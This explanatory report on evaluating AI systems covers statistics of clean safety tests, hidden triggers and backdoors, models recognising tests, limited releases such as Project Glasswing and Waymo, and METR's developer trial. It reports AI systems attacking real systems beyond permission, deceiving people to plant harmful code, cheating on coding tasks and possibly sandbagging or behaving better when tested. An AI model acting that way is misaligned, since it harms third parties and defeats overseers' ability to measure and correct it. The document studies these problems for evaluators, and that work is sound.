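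Arena first responded that it published scores only for models that developers released. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this did not address the main problem, because a company could test dozens of variants and release the one with the highest score. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting how many variants a developer can test at once.

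In a safety evaluation, the developer may prefer a low score for dangerous capability. Under the same assumptions, publishing the lowest of ten results would make the system look about 15 points less capable than it is. Whether the developer prefers a high or a low score, readers need to know how many tests were run and why the published one was chosen.

### Questions to put to an external evaluation report

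1. **Which version did the evaluators test, and when?** If the developer later changed the model or its safeguards, the report should say which results still apply.
2. **Which safeguards were on?** Results with safeguards on do not give an upper limit on what the model can do.
3. **How many requests did the model refuse or a filter block?** If the evaluators counted these as failures, the capability score may be too low. If they dropped them, the score covers only the requests that remained.
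4. **What could the evaluators see and change?** If they had only black-box access, they may have missed behaviours that show up in the model's internals.
5. **What did the developer tell them, and could they check it?** An assurance about internal tests is weaker evidence than the transcripts.
6. **How many working days did they have?** The report should name any tests that they had to shorten, skip or leave unrepeated.
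7. **How many variants and tests are missing from the report?** If the developer chose the published result after seeing the others, ask for the full set or a new test of the chosen version.
8. **Who selected and paid the evaluators, and who controlled publication?** The report should disclose financial ties and any right the developer had to delay, edit or block the findings.

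## Judging what a test without harmful behaviour shows

Even when evaluators have the right version of a system and enough time, they may see no harmful behaviour in a safety test. Such a result suggests an upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs, but only under conditions like those of the test. In use, the system may meet situations that the test left out. It may also have behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested.

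### The arithmetic of zero events

If a behaviour occurs at rate ε and the tests are independent, the chance of not seeing it in m tests is (1 − ε)^m. For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs on average, the chance of missing it in 1,000 tests is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it, and about 4,600 for a 99% chance.

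When m independent trials show no harmful behaviour, the evaluator can still set an upper limit on its rate, ε. The limit is the rate at which a test would have had only a 5% chance of showing no harmful behaviour. Solving (1 − ε)^m = 0.05 gives roughly 3/m, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean tests | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour | 95% upper limit on the rate | Events this would allow in a million uses |
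|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |

People use a popular system far more often than any evaluator can test it. An evaluator would need about 3 million tests without harmful behaviour to bring the upper limit on the rate of such behaviour down to one in a million uses.

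Repeated runs of the same scenario add less evidence than the formula suggests. Suppose the 1,000 tests consist of 50 scenarios run 20 times each, and the system misbehaves either in every run of a scenario or in none. The evaluator then has only 50 independent results, and the upper limit on misbehaviour is about 6% of scenarios instead of 0.3% of runs.

The limit also assumes that someone would have noticed the behaviour. If graders catch only half of the harmful runs, 1,000 tests with no harmful behaviour detected give a limit of 6 in 1,000. In 2026, Anthropic learned that it had missed an incident in which one of its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during a cyber test. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. It had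 overlooked a set of runs with internet access, and one of these contained a fourth.

Anthropic also checked whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the most serious case, because that reasoning described the systems under attack as simulated. Evaluators can estimate how much their graders miss by hiding known examples of the behaviour among the transcripts.

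### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate for the mix of situations in the test, which may differ from the mix in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on roads that seldom have snow. If the car fails in snow, the tests will hardly show it, but someone who lives in a snowy region will experience the failure on almost every trip.

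The preprint states this as a theorem. It describes an unsafe system as one with a hidden switch that certain inputs, called triggers, turn on. Triggers make up at most a share ε of the tests and at least a share δ of the inputs in use, where δ > ε. The unsafe system gives exactly the same outputs as a safe one except on triggers, where their outputs never match. The evaluator sees only outputs and draws m tests at random.

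If no test happens to contain a trigger, which has a probability of at least (1 − ε)^m, the evaluator gets the same results from both systems. Their average harm in use nevertheless differs by at least δL, where L is the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs on a scale from 0 to 1. Any estimate the evaluator gives must therefore be wrong for at least one of them. Srivastava proves that, for whichever system the estimate fits worse, the expected error is at least

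(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

The 4 is conservative. When the two systems give identical results, the errors for the two add up to at least δL, so a more direct argument would replace the 4 with a 2.

Suppose a trigger appears in 1 in 10,000 tests and 1 in 5 uses, and the system always does harm when one appears. In that case, 1,000 tests have a 90% chance of containing no trigger. If they contain none, the evaluator would report an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of harm, although the system does harm in 20% of uses. The theorem guarantees an expected error of at least 4.5 percentage points for one of the two systems.

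The theorem proves that such a system could go undetected by the tests, but not that anyone has built one. Srivastava says the bounds concern worst cases and do not imply that typical trained models have hidden switches. The theorem also assumes that tests are drawn at random from a fixed collection, whereas an evaluator who knows that customers drive in snow can add tests in snow.

For evaluators who choose each test in light of earlier results, the preprint proves a much weaker bound, (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is about 0.002 percentage points in the example. The bound is so small because the proof places triggers at random among all inputs, so on average they are as rare in use as in tests. Srivastava uses cryptography to construct triggers that are common in use but that no practical search can find. In this construction, whoever supplies the inputs in use holds a secret key that the evaluator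 lacks. That could describe a deliberate back door, but it is a poor model of a flaw that arises by accident in training.

Real systems also tend to show detectable signs of harmful tendencies. Anthropic attributes its incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing. It had already described milder forms of both in earlier system cards, the reports that accompany its models. The assumption of identical outputs therefore did not hold, and there were signs for evaluators to detect. Even so, the pre-release audits did not warn Anthropic of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within the permitted scope, so ε was zero for that combination.

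Whether a system behaves harmfully could also depend on its chances of getting away with it. AISI tested three Anthropic models for sabotage of research and found none, but noted that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. If such a model seldom had that confidence during tests, the tests would rarely show the behaviour.

The last result in Srivastava's preprint makes a stronger case for obtaining records of real use than for probing the model's internals. The evaluator in this result has samples of real use, which the other evaluators lack, and a probe, a program meant to detect the hidden switch from the model's internals. If the probe correctly classifies 90% of triggers and 90% of other inputs, about 62,000 samples of use and as many tests are enough to estimate the average harm to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. By the same inequality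 that the preprint uses, an evaluator who could grade the outputs directly would need only about 740 of those samples and no probe.

### AISI's tests with live internet access

In July 2026, AISI had seven models attempt a cyber challenge on two simulated networks, for 122 runs in total. It left the internet connection open so the models could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full capability. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of the runs, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, a model deceived people while trying to get harmful code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

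Unsanctioned actions therefore occurred in 8.2% of the 122 runs, with a 95% interval from 4.5% to 14.4%. This rate counts each run once, whereas dividing the 19 actions by 122 would give 15.6% by counting some runs several times. The rate also varied widely between models, as these calculations from AISI's counts show.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval or upper limit |
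|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | at most 7% |

All these intervals assume independent runs, but the runs were not independent. One system left messages, accounts and files in public places, and later systems found and used them. The intervals are therefore too narrow.

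Without internet access, none of the 19 actions would have been possible. AISI would have recorded no events in 122 runs, and the rule of three would have given an upper limit of about 2.5%. That is less than a third of the rate AISI observed with access. More runs without access would have pushed the limit even further below that rate.

Evaluators can record an attempted attack in a closed environment only if they build a target into it. In September, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations with such targets and found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks on the simulated software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

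The 8.2% rate comes from tests that differed from ordinary use. AISI had instructed the systems to attempt a cyberattack, with classifiers off, and nobody had told the systems to stay off the wider internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the system to conclude that no solution existed within the task's intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to misbehave, though some systems did so even when they had the instructions they needed. Most customers' requests have none of these features, so their rate is probably much lower. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

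The figure also comes from an evaluation that triggered a security alert, not from a random sample of AISI's evaluations. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic from one run, and staff then reviewed the other runs. If nobody had noticed the traffic, AISI might have recorded the evaluation as free of harmful behaviour. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI has since scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

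### When a system recognises the test

AISI could not establish when the systems understood that they were acting on the real world. The same uncertainty affects tests that find no harmful behaviour, because a system may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would elsewhere.

Test environments contain many clues. In April 2026, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (an isolated test computer) and tried to hide its surroundings from it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

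Anthropic's system cards give several figures for how often its models recognise tests, but the figures do not all measure the same thing. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, openly remarked on being tested or refused to answer about 13% of the time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

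Anthropic's newer score runs from 1 to 10. An investigator examines the model's internals, and a judge gives 6 or more if the model's awareness of a test is connected to a concrete choice it made. In November 2026, Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These four figures share a scale, so the rise among them is informative, unlike the jump from 13% to 43%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) objects that the system card does not estimate how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction.

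Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the firm Neo Research found that other developers' models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognise tests.

If a system never misbehaves in tests it recognises, only the remaining tests count towards the upper limit. If it recognised 40% of 1,000 clean tests, the limit rises from 3 to 5 in 1,000. If it recognised 90%, the limit rises to 30 in 1,000. This correction is still too simple, because a system may recognise some kinds of test more often than others. Mythos Preview recognised tests more often in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as those that test whether a model resists being shut down.

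Recognising a test does not necessarily make a system look safer. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six OpenAI models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in anonymised records of real Codex use. The test checked whether a system respects warnings it comes across during a task. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases, so the models sometimes mistook real work for a test.

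A model's success depended more on what it thought the test was measuring than on whether it noticed it was being tested. The success rate was 46.1% overall, 61.3% when the model correctly guessed that the test was about warnings, and 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material. In the last case, the model may have mistaken the warning for a planted instruction. Hsu and Arnesen checked the effect by changing what they told the models. Telling them only that they were in a test made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised performance substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it.

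*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a related pattern in the open model Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of ability than when it treated the request as a test of safety.

One recent model cheated much less when its prompt mentioned a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), another forum post, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a programming task that offered an easy shortcut. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the results tentative. Together with OpenAI's results, they suggest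 that evaluators should measure the direction of the effect separately for each model and each test.

### Suppressing recognition and making tests more realistic

Evaluators can try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, then repeat the test. Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing patterns in its internal activity that represent fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognition explained only part of its improvement. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, also reports that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. Changing a model's internals may also affect its behaviour in other ways, so results from the modified model may not fully apply to the one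 in use.

Counting models' remarks about tests takes less effort but misses unspoken recognition. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no such remarks from most of the open models it surveyed, which could mean that they did not recognise the tests or that they recognised them without saying so. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. The company adds that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, which would make those results too low.

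A model's stated belief can also be wrong or insincere. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. Anthropic reran the model from various points in the transcript after adding signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. New copies of the model shown single pieces of the original evidence, without the rest of the transcript, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic now regrets its early claim, based on the model's own statements, that the model had believed it was in a simulation.

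The company then rebuilt the scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. The lower rate is encouraging, but nobody knows how often the newer models would do the same to a real system.

Better tests should give models fewer clues that they are being tested. OpenAI builds some simulations from anonymised real conversations, but the company warns, according to Infobae, that inconsistencies in the simulated tool replies can still reveal the test. Newer models notice such flaws more easily, so an environment that seemed real to one generation may look artificial to the next. Evaluators therefore have to update their tests and measure test recognition again for every new model.

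A test can also seem real to the model but cover the wrong situation. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a model that designs a company's security in a test and takes the task for real work. If the developer later uses the model in a different security role, its good behaviour in the test may not carry over.

OpenAI tries to reduce this mismatch by building tests from failures it has observed in its own use of a model. It argues that tests should match the kinds and lengths of task found in real use. OpenAI says that improving a model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. However, such tests cover only failures that someone has already seen.

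Comparing test results with records of use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, shows the size and direction of the gap between them. They matched test cases to real ones only approximately, so part of the difference could arise because the test cases were harder. They also studied a frequent decision, whereas rare harms require many records. To show with 95% confidence that a harm occurs no more than once in 100,000 uses, a developer would need records of about 300,000 uses with no instance of the harm, and its graders would have to catch every case.

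## Drawing conclusions from a limited release

Records of real use can cover situations that a test left out. The first records usually come from a limited release, in which a company restricts who can use a system, where, or for what purposes. Someone planning a wider release has to work out how much of this evidence will still apply.

The evaluator first describes who used the system in the limited release, where, for what and how much, then does the same for the people and places expected in the wider release. For each group in both releases, the evaluator weights the rate observed in the limited release by the group's expected share of future use. The evaluator lists groups that appear only in the wider release separately, because the limited release contains no evidence about them.

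### From 1.9 to 8.2 incidents per 10,000 uses

Suppose vetted users of a system cause 1 incident per 10,000 uses and general users cause 10. In a trial, vetted users account for 90% of the uses, so the overall rate per 10,000 is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

The company expects vetted users to account for only 20% of uses after a full release. With those shares, the rate becomes

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2

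The rate is more than four times as high, although the system and each group's behavior are unchanged. A company that planned for 1.9 would have prepared for less than a quarter of the incidents.

The 8.2 is less certain than the 1.9 because it depends mostly on general users, the smaller group in the trial. If the trial had 100,000 uses, general users made 10,000 of them and caused 10 incidents. With so few incidents, the 95% interval for their rate runs from about 5 to 18 per 10,000, and the estimate for the full release could be from about 4 to 15. If general users had made only 1,000 of the uses, they might well have caused no incidents, and the upper limit on their rate would then have been 30 per 10,000.

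Reweighting also assumes that people in each group will behave after the release as they did in the trial. General users who join a trial may be unusually keen, or careful because they know the company is watching. The evaluator can reduce this problem by dividing users more finely, for example by purpose, as long as each group still has enough uses to give a reliable rate.

### Why no weighting helps with an absent group

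If the trial had only vetted users, the rate after release would be 0.2 + 0.8r, where r is the unknown rate for general users. Reweighting could not estimate r, because it works by multiplying each group's results by a factor, and the trial would have no results for general users. Its data would be equally consistent with r = 0 and with an incident on every use. As with the untested tasks, more data from vetted users would not help.

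An analyst who leaves out general users and scales the other weights up to 100% gets 1 incident per 10,000. This assumes that general users are as careful as vetted ones. Records from a similar product can replace this assumption. If they suggest that general users cause incidents at no more than 20 times the rate of vetted users, the rate after release is at most 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 20, or 16.2 per 10,000. This limit depends on how well the other product's records apply to this one.

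The list of groups absent from a limited release should state how much harm each could do, as well as its size, because even a tiny group can matter. If attackers account for 1 in 10,000 uses and succeed half the time, they add only 0.5 incidents per 10,000 uses, but those incidents may do most of the damage.

### Who had access to Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. ASIS's *Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic shared it with selected companies instead. About 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, received access through the Project Glasswing programme to find and fix flaws in important software.

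Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't say how much effort went into each search, so part of the difference may come from a more thorough search.

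In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. It chose organisations where a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the original group had few members from power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. The results from April and May are therefore weak evidence about software in those industries.

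Later versions of the model reached more users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a period, after which Anthropic restored access for some US organisations. By November, vetted security teams and life scientists could apply to use Mythos 5.2. The more widely available Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas.

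The two groups of users differ in both intentions and access, so comparing their incident rates could not isolate the effect of the safeguards. Reweighting the users would not solve this, because the general public has never used the version without those safeguards.

### What outsiders could check

Security researchers usually wait 90 days before disclosing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch appears, so users have time to update. Anthropic followed this convention, and in May it published mainly totals and a few examples.

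The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 and concluded that the model had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

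That estimate is sound if the checked reports resemble the unchecked ones, but Anthropic does not explain how it chose them. If reviewers took the clearest reports first, the rest will contain more false alarms. Without assumptions about the 4,450 unchecked reports, the number of high or critical flaws could be anywhere from 1,094 to 5,544. The checks also cover only what the model reported, so they don't measure how many flaws it missed.

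Members of the public could inspect few of the 6,202 flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers by then. Maintainers had patched 75 of these, and 65, about 1% of the 6,202, had public advisories. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, traced one example, a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that an Anthropic researcher had described. He found a matching fix from March 2026 in code of about that age. His check supports that example but cannot confirm a total in the thousands.

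Some outside organisations tested the model directly. AISI ran the cyber tests described earlier, and the security company XBOW called the model a significant step up on its test of website attacks. These results are better evidence of what the model can do than of how often people would misuse it.

### What the partners' results show about attackers

The open-source results are better evidence of what attackers could do than the partners' results are. An attacker with the same model could read the same public code and find many of the same flaws. But the partners searched software they build or maintain, with knowledge and access that an outsider would often lack.

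An attacker also has to turn a flaw into a working attack. Willison quotes Anthropic on an experiment with flaws in Firefox 147, in which Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times, while Opus 4.6 produced only two in several hundred attempts. This suggests that attackers using Mythos Preview would have little trouble exploiting flaws in software like Firefox. The experiment doesn't show how many attackers would try, what they would target, or how often defenders would stop them. Project Glasswing can't show this either, because the organisations Anthropic admitted wanted to defend software.

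The limited release also did not include the general public, so the results do not show how often ordinary customers would misuse the model or how much it would help them in other work.

Even the benefits to defenders depend on who receives the reports of flaws. In three weeks, business customers used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly because they were fixing their own code. Open-source projects often rely on volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. An evaluator who assumed open-source projects patched flaws at the same rate would greatly overestimate how quickly they became safer.

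### The arguments over restricting Mythos Preview

Anthropic justifies the restriction by arguing that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. A general release would have made attacks cheap and easy for almost anyone, while maintainers needed two weeks on average to patch each serious flaw. The restriction gave defenders a head start, but it could only be a short one, because in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

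Willison supported the decision but noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create publicity. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the claim, chose the partners and published the totals. The restriction shut out most defenders. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools, but by June it had given access to about 200 organisations.

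Reviewers confirmed 1,094 flaws, which are hard to dismiss as publicity and make the case for a temporary restriction credible. They do not justify excluding any particular group of defenders, because Anthropic has not published a comparison of the harm that different groups would do with access.

### How Waymo matches human drivers to its own roads

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has a much better record of its limited release. It runs taxis with no human driver in parts of Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that they drove a total of 271.3 million miles up to June 2026.

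A comparison with the average American driver would be unfair, because crash rates differ between cities and between streets. Waymo's researchers therefore start with police-reported crashes and the distance driven by passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. They then use the method of Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, to weight the human crash rate by place. The matched human rate is

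B = Σ w_c r_c

where r_c is the human crash rate in a small area c, and w_c is the share of Waymo's miles in that area.

Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their citywide average is 3. If Waymo does three quarters of its driving downtown, human drivers with the same mix of driving would average 5. A Waymo rate of 2 would be 33% below the citywide human average but 60% below the human average for the same mix.

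*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the latest peer-reviewed comparison, covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026). Waymo has since extended the analysis to June 2026 using the same methods, and published the newer figures on its website.

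| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Matched human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row represents about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate.

### Crashes that human drivers do not report

Companies with driverless cars must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and until June 2025 they had to include even trivial contacts. Human drivers often don't call the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower, rather than 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates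 in the other two rows, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, made the opposite correction. They removed driverless crashes that a person would not have reported, rather than adding unreported human crashes. They read descriptions of 736 crashes from several companies and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of them. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The study is a preprint and its judgements are subjective, but it reaches the same broad conclusion using a different method.

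Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure comes from just two crashes, so Waymo's true rate there could have been anywhere from about an eighth to nearly four times the human rate.

Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the small difference in San Francisco. This fits Teoh and colleagues' finding that Waymo's injury crash rate there was 76% lower.

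The choice of streets probably also matters. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with the average for the whole urban area. After adjustment for unreported crashes, their human injury rate for Phoenix is 1.96 per million miles, almost identical to Waymo's benchmark of 1.95. The same adjustment for San Francisco gives 1.87, but Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The two analyses use different areas and years, and Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. The 90% reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports for San Francisco therefore depends heavily on how the benchmark is matched to Waymo's driving, which is the first step worth checking.

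### Road mix, empty cars and the average driver

Comparing Waymo with human drivers in the same places does not remove every difference in driving conditions. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Determining which kind of road was safer for Waymo would also require the distance it drove at each speed limit.

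Waymo's benchmarks also don't account for time of day. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage figures behind the benchmarks are annual averages. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues use a new source of mileage data to address this. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. If that is because Waymo does more of its driving at night, the current benchmarks understate its advantage.

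Driverless cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Jang examined driverless crashes from all companies and found that 28% caused an injury, compared with 66% of the human crashes. The figure was 44% for driverless cars with someone inside, so empty cars explain about 42% of that gap. Empty cars explain less of Waymo's advantage per mile. Airbags open whether or not the car has passengers, and Waymo's rate of airbag crashes is also 82% below the human rate.

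Critics also object to using the average human driver as a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Streetsblog calls this standard far too low, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car "safe". Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on current road safety, and that nobody has reliable data on how many miles sober, attentive drivers travel. It does cite an insurance study, then under peer review, that used a stricter standard, drivers of the newest cars. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims than those drivers and 88% fewer than drivers in general, so the age of the cars accounts for little of the difference.

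### Fatal crashes and conditions that Waymo avoids

Human drivers in the IIHS data had about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had 1.1 fatal crashes in the study's 50 million miles. It had none, but a fleet as dangerous as the average human driver would have had a one in three chance of the same result. Over 271 million miles, the human rate would produce about six fatal crashes, and Waymo would need to have had no more than one to show a clear difference. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately, so it counts them with serious injuries.

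Matching adjusts the human crash rate to the places where Waymo drove, but it does not predict how Waymo will do elsewhere. For a new city, the evaluator should reweight Waymo's own rates. The company's injury crash rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, so the rate in a city with streets and traffic like those of Los Angeles should be closer to 0.86 than to the overall 0.67.

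Waymo's data has no crash rate for snow to reweight, because the cities it covers get hardly any. The comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven too little on them. Suspending the service in bad weather creates further gaps. According to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta when its cars could not handle floods. Stopping was sensible, but the record will omit any crashes the cars might have had in the floods while including those of people who kept driving.

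Waymo's results also cannot be applied to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that no other company provides the driverless mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Jang's study includes those companies by comparing the share of each type of crash instead. The share of crashes involving only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. But a smaller share can go with a higher rate. If a company's cars have 100 crashes in a million miles, 10 of them single-vehicle, and human drivers have 4 in the same distance, one of them single-vehicle, the company's share is 10% and the human share is 25%, even though the company has ten times as many single-vehicle crashes.

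### What an evaluator can correct in each case

| | Project Glasswing | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | No figures for how much code each partner searched | Miles driven in each city and small area |
| Comparison group | No matched group working without the model | Human drivers in the same places |
| Differences that weighting can correct | Kinds of software, if Anthropic publishes separate results | Where Waymo and human drivers drive |
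| What outsiders can repeat | Checks of flaws that are already public | The main calculations, from data that anyone can download |
| Groups or conditions without evidence | Attackers, and the public without safeguards | Snow |

Anthropic could narrow the difference by publishing, for each kind of software, the amount of code searched, the number of reports and the share that reviewers confirmed. An electricity company could then use the rates for software like its own instead of the overall 90.6%.

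Waymo can test its cars in snow by sending them to a snowy city with human supervisors, but Anthropic cannot enrol real attackers in a trial. It can ask security experts to imitate them, but the results will depend on how closely the experts match real attackers in skill, patience and choice of targets.

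## Correcting studies for the people and tasks that stay out

In a limited release, the company decides who takes part. Paid volunteers in an experiment can also affect the sample by declining to join, keeping some of their work out of the study or leaving early. Random assignment does not correct for this because it covers only the people and tasks already in the study. METR encountered this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers.

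### METR's first trial with developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, which tested the AI tools of February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed the tasks in advance and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. METR paid them $150 an hour.

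The researchers measured the change in working time as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and even after the trial they believed it had saved them 20%.

Developers could decide not to use AI on a task that allowed it, so S measures the effect of having access to AI. The result also applies to a narrow group. Someone who has worked on a program for five years often knows what to change without help, and Becker and colleagues say their findings do not imply that AI is useless in other settings. They also told developers to split tasks longer than two hours, but the tasks still took two hours on average, so many must have overrun. Splitting tasks leaves out a developer handing an AI agent a whole day's work,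 which was uncommon in early 2025 but matters more now.

### Why METR distrusted its second result

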